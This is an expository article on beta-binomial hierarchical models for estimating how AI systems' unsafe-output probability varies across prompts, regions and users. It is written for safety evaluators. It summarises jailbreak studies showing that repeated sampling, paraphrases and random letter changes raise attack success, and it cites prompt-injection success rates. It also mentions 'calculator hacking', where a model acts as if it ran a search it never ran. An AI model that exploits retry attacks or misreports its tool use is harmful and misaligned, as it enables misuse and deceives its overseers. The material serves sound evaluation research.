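# Hierarchical models for the spread of misbehavior risk across prompts and users

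## The unsafe-output probability of a prompt and how it varies

A hierarchical model of misbehavior risk is a statistical model in which each prompt, group of prompts or user has its own probability of getting an unsafe output from an AI system. Those probabilities come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from the same data. Safety testers need such a model because they seldom have much data on any single prompt. Test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Testers often sample only one or a few outputs per prompt. Even ten safe outputs in a row can't distinguish a perfectly safe prompt from one that fails 5% of the time, since the latter will produce ten safe outputs more often than not.

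### Why one prompt gives both safe and unsafe outputs

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to these probabilities. An early draw can greatly affect the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero, or "greedy" decoding, the software always takes the most probable token and produces nearly the same text every time.

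Greedy decoding can miss harmful outputs that appear under repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attack wording added. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy output was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of this difference could come from errors in the automatic labelling, since a labeller that wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of requests even if every output were safe. Olmo's 17.9%, measured with the same labeller, suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's outputs.

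The *unsafe-output probability* of a prompt, written θ, is the chance that a judge labels one output sampled for that prompt unsafe. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a language model. The definition assumes a fixed model, sampling settings, system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text) and judge, and changing any of these can change θ. An evaluator with unlimited outputs could measure θ exactly, as the share labeled unsafe.

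Jones and colleagues call θ the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it the query-risk. Papers also differ in what they count as one try, which matters when comparing their numbers. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, note that if the judge is itself random, θ describes the whole evaluation pipeline rather than the model alone. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) also include the attack in each try, which draws a new rewording of the request from an automated attacker, then a new response, then a new verdict. A θ of 10% in that set-up describes a request under attack, so it is not comparable to a θ of 10% for one fixed wording.

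### Outputs, prompts, regions and users

Even with θ fixed, outputs differ by chance. If a prompt has θ = 2%, ten outputs include no unsafe ones 82% of the time, and a hundred outputs include none 13% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) gives an example from a small Gemma model, with 100 outputs for each prompt and temperature. The estimated failure probability was near zero with few samples and settled only after a moderate number, and the paper concludes that shallow testing understates risk. That conclusion is fair for the typical prompt but need not hold for the average over many prompts, because the share of unsafe outputs is an unbiased estimate of θ at any sample size. With ten outputs per prompt, the few prompts that happen to show one unsafe output offset those that show none.

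Prompts differ far more than chance would explain. Kher and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini on 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, but the researchers estimated a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one prompt in the set less than 2% of the time.

Wording alone can greatly change a prompt's unsafe-output probability. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, with no attempt at an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful output rose from about one in a million to 0.19 under the worst paraphrase. That example was selected as the worst of 25, but shifts of several orders of magnitude occurred across the set.

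The level above single prompts is the *prompt region*, a group of prompts that an analyst treats together, such as a topic, a language or a cluster of similar texts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models by risk category and reports failure probabilities under repeated sampling that differ strongly between categories as well as between models. Risk also varies between users, because it depends on which prompts a user sends and how many. Two people can therefore run very different risks with the same model and settings, even when θ is the same for every prompt either might type.

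These levels are sometimes nested. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, describes evaluation data as repeated outputs within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Other groupings cross. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of why accuracy differs between languages, every language appears with every model and every benchmark. Users and topics also cross, since one user asks about many topics and many users ask about the same topic.

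### Binomial counts and a beta distribution of risks

Suppose an evaluator draws n outputs to one prompt, each in a fresh conversation, and the judge labels k of them unsafe. If the draws are independent and θ stays the same, k follows a *binomial distribution*:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

With θ = 5% and n = 10, the chance of seeing no unsafe output is 60%, and the chance of seeing two or more is 9%.

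The binomial distribution describes random variation in the number of unsafe outputs from a single prompt. Describing differences between prompts requires a distribution for θ itself, usually the *beta distribution*. It covers the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) and mean α / (α + β). The density is flat when α and β are both 1 and forms a hump around the mean when both are large. When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as θ approaches zero. Safety data often have this last shape. Feng and colleagues found that common attack methods tend to give fits with α below 1 and β below 2. A model with beta-distributed θ and binomial counts is a *beta-binomial model*.

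As an example, an invented dataset has 200 prompts, each with a θ drawn from a Beta(0.2, 3.8) distribution, and 10 outputs per prompt. The mean of θ is 0.2 / 4, or 5%. The density is highest near zero, falls steeply within the first percentage point, and has a long, thin tail to the right. On average, about 70 of the 200 prompts have a θ below 0.1% and about 110 have one below 1%. About 32 are above 10%, about 15 above 20%, and one or two above 50%. The median is only 0.6%, so a prompt with the mean θ of 5% is much riskier than most prompts in the set.

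An evaluator sees none of these values, only 200 counts between 0 and 10, but the counts still reflect the spread. If all 200 prompts had θ = 5% exactly, about 120 of them would show no unsafe output and about 2 would show three or more. Under Beta(0.2, 3.8), the expected numbers are 152 and 13. That is too many prompts at both extremes to fit a single rate, and a hierarchical model uses this excess to estimate how much θ varies.

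The *prior distribution* of θ gives the probabilities of its possible values before anyone has seen an output to the prompt, and the *posterior distribution* gives them afterwards. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and k of n outputs are unsafe, the posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k). In the invented dataset, a prompt with 0 unsafe outputs in 10 has the posterior Beta(0.2, 13.8), whose mean is 1.4%, and a prompt with 3 in 10 has the posterior Beta(3.2, 10.8), whose mean is 23%.

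### Three ways to estimate 200 prompts

*Complete pooling* treats all prompts as having the same θ. The evaluator counts about 100 unsafe outputs in 2,000 across all prompts and assigns 5% to each prompt, which is a precise estimate but wrong for nearly every one.

*No pooling* treats the prompts as unrelated and estimates each prompt's θ from its own 10 outputs. The simplest version uses the raw rate k / 10, which can take only eleven values. It gives an estimate of zero for about 152 prompts, though every prompt in the dataset has a θ above zero. The problem is worse when unsafe outputs are rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with probabilities around one in a million, which 10 generations will almost never reveal.

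*Partial pooling* gives each prompt its own θ but treats these values as draws from a common distribution, which serves as the prior for every prompt. The table uses the distribution's true parameters, α = 0.2 and β = 3.8, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the counts.

| Unsafe outputs in 10 | Expected number of the 200 prompts | Complete pooling | No pooling (raw rate) | Partial pooling |
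|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 5% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 24 | 5% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 11 | 5% | 20% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 6 | 5% | 30% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 5% | 50% | 37.1% |

Partial pooling moves every raw rate towards 5%, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. Here the common distribution has the same weight as 4 extra outputs, and the prompt has 10 of its own, so the estimate still depends mostly on the prompt's own data. The drawback is that shrinkage also moves the estimates for prompts that really are exceptional towards 5%, along with those for prompts that were just lucky or unlucky.

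A Bayesian version of no pooling avoids estimates of zero, but it can overestimate the rate of rare failures. Bob Carpenter's tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, fits all three approaches to repeated yes/no trials, and its no-pooling model gives every unit a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). This prior does little harm in the tutorial's example, baseball batting averages, but much more when failures are rare. A prompt with 0 unsafe outputs in 10 would get an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%, and the 200 estimates in the invented dataset would average 12.5% when the truth is 5%. The prior strongly affects the estimates when there is so little data per prompt, which is a good reason to learn it from the other prompts.

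The baseball estimates can also be checked against later results. They use the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in the 1970 season. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits, a rate of .400. Complete pooling gives .27 for every player, and partial pooling with a beta distribution gives Clemente .32. He hit .346 over the rest of the season. Max Alvis, last in the table at .156, had a partially pooled estimate of .22 and then hit .200. Partial pooling came closest in both cases. Two players are little evidence, and partial pooling helps more when there are fewer data. When Luettgau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, the hierarchical estimates for the two domains were close to the raw averages. An evaluator with ten outputs per prompt has a sample size much closer to the 45 at-bats per player, so partial pooling should make more difference.

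### Where the methods come from

The beta-binomial model has long been used in educational testing, where the examinee takes the place of the prompt and the test questions take the place of the outputs. The "true score", the share of all possible questions that the examinee would get right, corresponds to θ. *A Strong True-Score Model for Polytomous Items* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2006) credits the two-parameter version to Keats and Lord in 1962. Frederic Lord then moved to a four-parameter beta distribution, which also lets the lowest and highest possible true scores vary. He reported in *True-Score Theory* (1964) that the four-parameter model fitted most of the score distributions examined, and published the theory as *A Strong True-Score Theory, with Applications* (1965). The 1964 report version of the 1965 paper lists several uses, including predicting how scores would spread if the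 test were longer. An evaluator faces the same problem when using 10 outputs per prompt to predict what 1,000 would show.

The idea of learning the prior from the data has a separate origin. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, treated an unknown parameter as a draw from a distribution that is itself unknown. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, date this work to 1951 and 1956 and discuss it alongside Charles Stein's 1956 result that, when a statistician estimates three or more normal means together, there are better estimates than the plain sample averages. Both results meant that similar problems could be solved better jointly than one by one. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, applied this idea to real data, including disease rates and the batting averages above.

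Evaluators of language models began using these tools seriously in 2025 and 2026. HiBayES applied partial pooling to benchmark scores, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools across subdomains in a similar way. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model to predict repeated success on reasoning questions, with ten samples for each question and configuration, and credits the approach to Kazdan and colleagues (2025). The work closest to safety has so far used only parts of these methods. Feng and colleagues estimate α and β from a whole set of harmful requests, but use them to forecast how often attacks succeed across the set rather than to estimate a probability for each request. Kher and colleagues estimate a probability for each prompt, but they give each one an independent beta prior and leave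 hierarchical modelling to future work.

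## When an average misbehavior rate is enough and when it misleads

Most safety evaluations report only the *misbehavior rate*, the average of θ over a stated population of prompts. For some questions this average is enough, and modeling how θ varies would add work without changing the answer.

### What the average settles

Suppose a service's requests are drawn independently from a population of prompts, and the model answers each request once. The chance that a request gets an unsafe answer, before its prompt is known, is m, the average of θ over the population. Over N requests, the expected number of unsafe answers is N × m, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − m)^N. Both depend on the distribution of θ only through m. With m = 5% and ten requests, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is 40%, whether all prompts carry the same small risk or a few prompts carry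 all of it.

Estimating the average also takes few outputs per prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open-weight models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organized by risk categories from regulation and company policy. They collected five outputs per prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of outputs were unsafe in the first run and 7.54% in the second. For Gemma 3n E4B, 0.63% were unsafe in both. On a fixed set of prompts, extra outputs reduce only the chance variation within each prompt, and the first run's 28,470 outputs per model had already averaged out most of it.

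The number of prompts with at least one unsafe output changed much more, from 771 to 1,554 for Qwen and from 84 to 290 for Gemma. Nearly three quarters of the prompts never failed in 150 tries with Qwen. All its unsafe outputs in the longer run came from the other 27%, which failed at an average rate of about 28%. This concentration can't be inferred from Qwen's average risk of 7.5% alone. If every prompt had carried that average risk, about 1,840 of the 5,694 would have failed within five outputs and practically all within 150.

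### Three populations with the same average

These three populations all have an average misbehavior rate of 5%. In the first, every prompt has θ = 5%. In the second, θ follows the Beta(0.2, 3.8) distribution of the invented dataset. In the third, one prompt in twenty always gives an unsafe output and the rest never do.

| | Every prompt at 5% | Beta(0.2, 3.8) | 5% of prompts at 100%, the rest at 0% |
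|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one output is unsafe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least one unsafe in 10 outputs, each to a new random prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| At least one unsafe in 10 outputs to one random prompt | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| The same in 100 outputs | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| The same in 1,000 outputs | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Typical highest θ among 200 prompts | 5% | 59% | 100% |

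The figures for repeated outputs in the middle column come from a formula that Feng and colleagues prove for beta-distributed risks. In its simplest form, the chance that N outputs to one random prompt are all safe is the product of (β + i) / (α + β + i) for i from 0 to N − 1. Here the product begins 3.8/4 × 4.8/5 × 5.8/6. Its first ten factors multiply to 0.76, so the chance of at least one unsafe output in ten is 0.24.

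Each factor is the chance that the next output is safe, given that all earlier outputs to that prompt were safe. The first factor is 95%. A safe output makes it slightly more likely that the prompt is low-risk, so the second factor is 96%, and the tenth is 98.5%. In the first population, a safe output gives no information about the prompt, so the factor stays at 95% and the chance of at least one unsafe output grows quickly with more tries. In the third, a prompt that gives one safe output is certain to be harmless, so further tries will never produce an unsafe one.

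In all three populations, ten outputs to one random prompt contain 0.5 unsafe outputs on average. As risk becomes more concentrated, these unsafe outputs come from fewer prompts. Among prompts with any unsafe output in ten, the average number is 1.2 in the first population, 2.1 in the second and 10 in the third. Concentration therefore lowers the chance that a random prompt fails at all. A prompt with misbehavior rate θ fails at least once in N outputs with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N, which rises more and more slowly as θ grows. Shifting some risk from a fairly safe prompt to a risky one therefore lowers the safe prompt's chance of failing more than it raises the risky one's. For a given average rate, the chance of at least one failure is highest when all prompts have the same rate. Concentration raises the worst prompt's rate, because if most prompts fall below the 5% average, some must rise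 well above it.

Which population is safest depends partly on what the user wants. Someone who needs an answer to one particular request and can try 100 times will almost certainly get it in the first population and will usually fail in the third. Someone who would accept any harmful answer can search the third population for a prompt that works every time. Blocking one prompt in twenty would remove only a twentieth of the risk in the first population, but all of it in the third if the operator could find the right prompts.

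### Repeated attempts can reverse a ranking

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found nearly equal averages with different spreads in real data. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations and drew 49 responses per prompt under each. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. As temperature rose, θ fell for many prompts, but more prompts moved from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes cancelled in the average but not in the share of prompts with at least one success, because a rise in θ from 0% to 2% raises the chance of at least one success in 49 tries from zero to 63%, while a fall from 60% to 50% barely changes that chance.

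Attack success rates can be misleading to compare when they allow different numbers of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method generated 392 responses per request, from which an automated scorer picked the most promising, while the second generated only one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being unsafe (θ = 1%), 392 tries will produce at least one unsafe response 98% of the time, so the difference in tries alone could produce a large gap. On a different set of 160 prompts, Llama 2 7B had a published single-response rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled up to 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, with no attack wording, the rate was 83%. They used a different judge and probably a different temperature from those behind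 the published figure, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The ranking of two attack methods can depend on how many attempts they get, even when both get the same number. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini over 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. One made random changes to the letters of the request, and the other used a language model trained to write attack text. The random changes succeeded less often on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained attacker by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained attacker on 75.2%. Under a second judge, the rates were lower, at 88.6% and 72.2%.

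Compare the third population above with one in which every prompt has θ = 2%. The uniform population has less than half the average risk, but after three tries 5.9% of its prompts have failed at least once, more than the 5% in the concentrated population. A ranking of attacks or models by average alone therefore holds for people who try once. For people who retry, the ranking should use the *success rate after N attempts*, the share of prompts that give at least one unsafe output in N tries, with N set to the number of tries they can make.

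The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. In the StrongREJECT experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both failed on 1.6% of requests under greedy decoding. With few random samples per request, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen, but by about 1,000 samples it had failed on more. At 10,000 samples, Llama had failed at least once on 74.0% of requests and Qwen on 63.9%. Phi-4, which had a greedy failure rate of 1.0%, reached only 27.1%. The increases from the greedy rates reflect a change in decoding as well as more samples, since greedy decoding doesn't estimate the average θ at temperature 1.0. The change in decoding doesn't explain the reversal between Llama and Qwen, which happened as the number of samples grew at one temperature.

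A success rate after many attempts can't substitute for the average either, because converting either figure into the other requires knowing how θ is spread across requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, and manual inspection found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. The paper notes that this figure does not itself estimate the chance of failure per response. The average would be only 0.54% if all the requests had the same θ, but 42% if 42% of the requests failed every time and the rest never did.

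### Threshold counts and the worst prompt

Kher and colleagues calculated three summaries from the same repeated outputs on each of four benchmarks: the average pass rate, the number of prompts with a pass rate above a chosen threshold, and the pass rate of the worst prompt. A pass is the desired outcome, so the worst prompt is the one with the lowest pass rate.

The average was most misleading on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational prompts on which a judge model chose between answers from gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. The judge preferred gpt-4o-mini with a probability above 75% on 23 prompts and preferred gpt-4.1-nano with the same reliability on about 20 others. Overall, it preferred gpt-4o-mini about half the time, so the average alone makes the two models look interchangeable. The same pattern would appear in a safety evaluation if two models had equal misbehavior rates but failed on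 different topics.

On 27 web-search questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, gpt-5.4-nano had an estimated average pass rate of 54%, but most likely only six of the questions had a pass rate above 90%. A single greedy run passed 17. Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability, but comparing 17 with six exaggerates by how much, since a question with a 70% pass rate will usually pass a single run. Comparing averages is fairer, and the greedy run's 63% was still above the estimated 54%.

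The worst prompt led to opposite conclusions on the other two benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the greedy run of gpt-5.4-mini failed 4 of 15 tasks. In repeated runs, two of those four tasks succeeded at least 10 times in 15. With a posterior probability of 0.9, even the hardest task had a pass rate of at least 3%, so an agent that can retry until it succeeds should eventually finish all of them. On JailbreakBench, the worst prompt almost never drew a refusal, so anyone who found it could get a harmful answer on nearly every attempt, even though the average looks reassuring.

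The worst prompt's misbehavior rate is hard to report fairly. The estimate depends on the few outputs to one prompt, so chance and the choice of prior affect it more than they affect the average. The rate also tends to rise as the test set grows. When prompts are drawn from the same Beta(0.2, 3.8) population, the highest θ is typically about 59% among 200 prompts and about 77% among 2,000, so the worst prompts from benchmarks of different sizes aren't comparable. A threshold count also grows with the test set, but dividing it by the number of prompts turns it into a share, which corrects for size.

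### A change in the mix of prompts

An average misbehavior rate depends on the mix of prompts, so it can change when the mix changes, even if the model and every θ stay the same. The spread of θ determines how much it can change. In the first of the three populations, the mix makes no difference. In the Beta(0.2, 3.8) population, the 16% of prompts with θ above 10% account for three quarters of all unsafe outputs. If those prompts grew from 16% to 32% of traffic, the misbehavior rate would rise from 5% to about 8.5%.

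An average misbehavior rate can mislead when rates differ widely between settings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to VentureBeat, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. It succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards. If nine in ten attacks occurred in the coding environment and the rest in the graphical interface, the average success rate would be 1.8%. If only one in ten occurred in the coding environment, the average would be 16.0%. Neither correctly calculated average would describe the risk in either setting.

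The figures for repeated attempts also suggest that the chance of success varied across attack scenarios within the graphical setting. The success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, about 98% of them would have succeeded within 20 attempts.

An evaluator needs θ for separate groups of prompts, not just the overall average, to reweight the results to a new mix.

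### Expected harm on representative traffic

If each unsafe output does about the same damage, total expected damage is the number of outputs times the average misbehavior rate times the damage per output, however unevenly θ varies. This holds even when users repeat prompts, as long as the average counts each prompt as often as users send it. This is a good argument for using the average, and it suggests that much of the trouble comes from averaging over the wrong prompts. Results on prompts that evaluators chose for their difficulty reveal little about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and the remedy is to sample real traffic.

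Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had a new model write another. They used the share of new replies that showed a given misbehavior as the forecast of its rate after the new model's release. They tested the method on releases in the GPT-5 series, for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Forecasts from production prompts selected because they had caused failures before were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. The median forecast missed the real rate by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*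 (2026).

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. Replacing the older conversations with ones from GPT-5.4's own deployment changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the mix of prompts was fairly stable from one release to the next. The choice of conversations mattered more when they were less like current traffic. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent traffic to 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats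 from 2023 and 2024.

Sampling real traffic can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing and targeted analysis for rare failures.

The argument from expected harm also assumes that harm adds up. This is roughly true of insults, since twenty are about twenty times as bad as one. But when instructions help someone carry out an attack, nearly all the damage comes from the first success. The relevant figure is then the chance that a determined person gets any unsafe answer, which depends on the spread of θ. The plain average can also mislead when severity differs between prompts. It overstates the expected damage if the most dangerous requests have a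 lower θ than mild ones, and understates it if they have a higher θ. An evaluator who can quantify severity can still use an average by weighting each prompt by its severity.

### Which decisions need the spread

| Decision | What it depends on | Is the average enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting how many unsafe outputs the same traffic will produce | Average θ, weighted by traffic | Yes |
| Choosing between two releases for ordinary use, when harm adds up | Average θ, weighted by traffic | Yes |
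| Judging resistance to people who retry | Success rate after N attempts | No |
| Deciding whether to block or fix particular prompts | Share of total risk in the riskiest prompts | No |
| Promising that no prompt in a set exceeds a limit | Highest θ in the set | No |
| Offering the model to a new group of users | θ for each group of prompts, and the new mix | Only if the mix stays the same |

An average misbehavior rate limits how many prompts can be very risky. If the average is 0.1%, at most 0.2% of prompts can have θ of 50% or above. When that limit is low enough for the decision, the average is all the evaluator needs. But for a service with a million distinct, equally common prompts, the limit still allows 2,000 that fail at least half the time, and only repeated outputs from the same prompts can show whether any exist.

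## Choosing prompts, repeated samples and a judge

An evaluator who can collect 2,000 outputs could send 2,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts ten times each. The first design measures the average misbehavior rate more precisely, but only the second gives information about how θ varies between prompts. Judge errors affect both designs, and collecting more outputs doesn't remove them.

### What one, two or ten outputs per prompt can show

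With one output per prompt, we can estimate only m, the average of θ. In the uniform population described earlier, θ = 5% for every prompt, while in the concentrated one, 5% of prompts always fail. Trying 2,000 prompts once each gives about 100 unsafe outputs in both populations, with exactly the same chance variation, so no analysis of one-output data can tell them apart.

Sampling a second output per prompt distinguishes the uniform population from the concentrated one. The chance that two outputs to the same random prompt are both unsafe is the average of θ², which is 0.25% in the uniform population and 5% in the concentrated one. Out of 1,000 prompts, two or three would give two unsafe outputs in the uniform population, and about 50 would in the concentrated one. Under the Beta(0.2, 3.8) distribution of the invented dataset, about 12 would.

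The j-th *moment* of the distribution is the average of θ^j. It equals the chance that j outputs to one random prompt are all unsafe. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) show that n outputs per prompt carry information about only the first n moments. To estimate the j-th moment, they take every set of j outputs to a prompt, calculate the share of sets in which all outputs are unsafe, and average this share over the prompts. For example, a prompt with 3 unsafe outputs in 10 has 45 pairs of outputs, and both outputs are unsafe in 3 of them, so its share for j = 2 is 3/45.

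Populations with the same first two moments can differ greatly in long-run risk. For example, a population in which about 21% of prompts have θ = 24% and the rest never fail has the same first two moments as Beta(0.2, 3.8), so two outputs per prompt can't distinguish them. But after 1,000 tries, 68% of the prompts in the beta population have failed at least once, against 21% in the other. An analyst who assumes a beta distribution can calculate α and β from two moments, but only that assumption rules out the 21% answer. Ten outputs per prompt provide eight more moments, which can help to check the assumption.

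Adding more prompts can't fully make up for having few outputs per prompt. Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated distribution by how far its values of θ would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. They prove that with n outputs per prompt, every method has an expected error above 1/(4n) for some distribution, however many prompts the evaluator tests. For ten outputs, this is 2.5 percentage points, half the average risk in the invented dataset. The bound describes the hardest distribution, so a real population may be easier to estimate.

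Good methods still do much better than raw rates. If an evaluator plots the 200 values of k/n, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, however many prompts there are. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, prove that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable gives an error proportional to 1/n when there are enough prompts. Quadrupling the outputs per prompt then cuts the error to a quarter instead of a half. They also point out that many distributions can tie for the best fit to the same counts.

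### Dividing a fixed number of outputs

The raw rate k/n of a randomly drawn prompt varies for two reasons. Prompts have different values of θ, which contributes Var(θ). For a prompt with a given θ, chance adds a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n, and this averages E(θ(1 − θ))/n over the population. The average of K independently drawn prompts has a K-th of the total variance:

Var(estimated mean) = [Var(θ) + E(θ(1 − θ))/n] / K

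More outputs per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. In the invented dataset, Var(θ) is 0.0095 and E(θ(1 − θ)) is 0.038. The table applies the formula to six ways of dividing 2,000 outputs among prompts. The last column gives the expected number of prompts with at least two unsafe outputs. These prompts provide most of the evidence that some prompts are much riskier than others.

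| Prompts × outputs | Standard error of the mean | Prompts with two or more unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 0.0049 | 0 |
| 1,000 × 2 | 0.0053 | 12 |
| 400 × 5 | 0.0065 | 23 |
| 200 × 10 | 0.0082 | 24 |
| 100 × 20 | 0.0107 | 20 |
| 40 × 50 | 0.0160 | 13 |

Sampling two outputs per prompt instead of one reduces precision only slightly and gives the first information about how risk varies across prompts. Beyond ten outputs per prompt, the estimate of the mean becomes less precise and fewer prompts are informative, because the evaluator is studying fewer prompts.

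Feng and colleagues reached a similar result in a simulation with 10,000 outputs and true values of α = 0.4 and β = 4. Their estimates of α varied least with about 10 outputs per prompt (1,000 prompts), and their estimates of β varied least with about 5 outputs per prompt. Their formula implies that the best number of outputs per prompt stays the same as the budget grows, so any increase should go to new prompts.

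The paper also tests different ways of splitting a fixed number of outputs between prompts and repeated samples, using real attack data and measuring the average error in predicted success rates after many attempts. It labels the two budgets as about 80,000 and 8,000 outputs, but multiplying prompts by outputs per prompt gives about 8,000 and 800. At 800 outputs, 80 prompts with 10 outputs each gave an error of 2.98 percentage points, against 3.46 for 40 prompts with 20 and 3.42 for 159 prompts with 5. At 8,000, all three splits gave errors between 2.15 and 2.27 points. The split therefore mattered mainly for the smaller budget, where the differences were still modest.

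Repeated sampling improves precision less when prompts differ more. Even with unlimited outputs per prompt, the variance of the mean can't fall below Var(θ)/K. Compared with one output per prompt, repeated sampling can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt. In the invented dataset ρ is 0.2, so the factor is 5. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median ρ of 0.74, which makes the factor only 1.34. On about 80% of problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The temperature was 0.3, and a higher one would probably lower ρ.

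Zhou and colleagues also show how much treating repeated runs as independent can misstate uncertainty. The resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on the same 99 problems, where only the variation within problems matters. In the invented dataset, the same mistake would give a standard error of 0.0049, when the correct figure is 0.0082 for new prompts and 0.0044 for the 200 tested ones.

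If new prompts are free, one output each is best for estimating the mean. But writing and checking a good prompt can cost far more than generating another output. If a prompt costs c times as much as an output, the best number of outputs per prompt under Zhou and colleagues' formula is √(c × E(θ(1 − θ)) / Var(θ)). For the invented dataset this is 2√c, or ten outputs when a prompt costs 25 times as much as an output. At the same cost ratio, the best number on Zhou and colleagues' coding benchmark is only two or three. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs there is to measure the spread, and that a pilot with two or three runs per problem is enough for that.

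Other work on capability benchmarks also favors breadth. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to differences between questions. Its allocation method adds new wordings of the instructions only after using all 200 available questions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs between new coding tasks and repeats. Their confidence intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling, which would need about twice as many outputs to match them. An evaluator looking for the riskiest prompts can also change the allocation as results come in.

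### Which prompts to test

The formulas assume that the evaluator draws prompts independently from a population of interest. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe the chosen set of prompts under one attack, model and judge, so a different set will have different values. An evaluator should therefore define the population before sampling from it.

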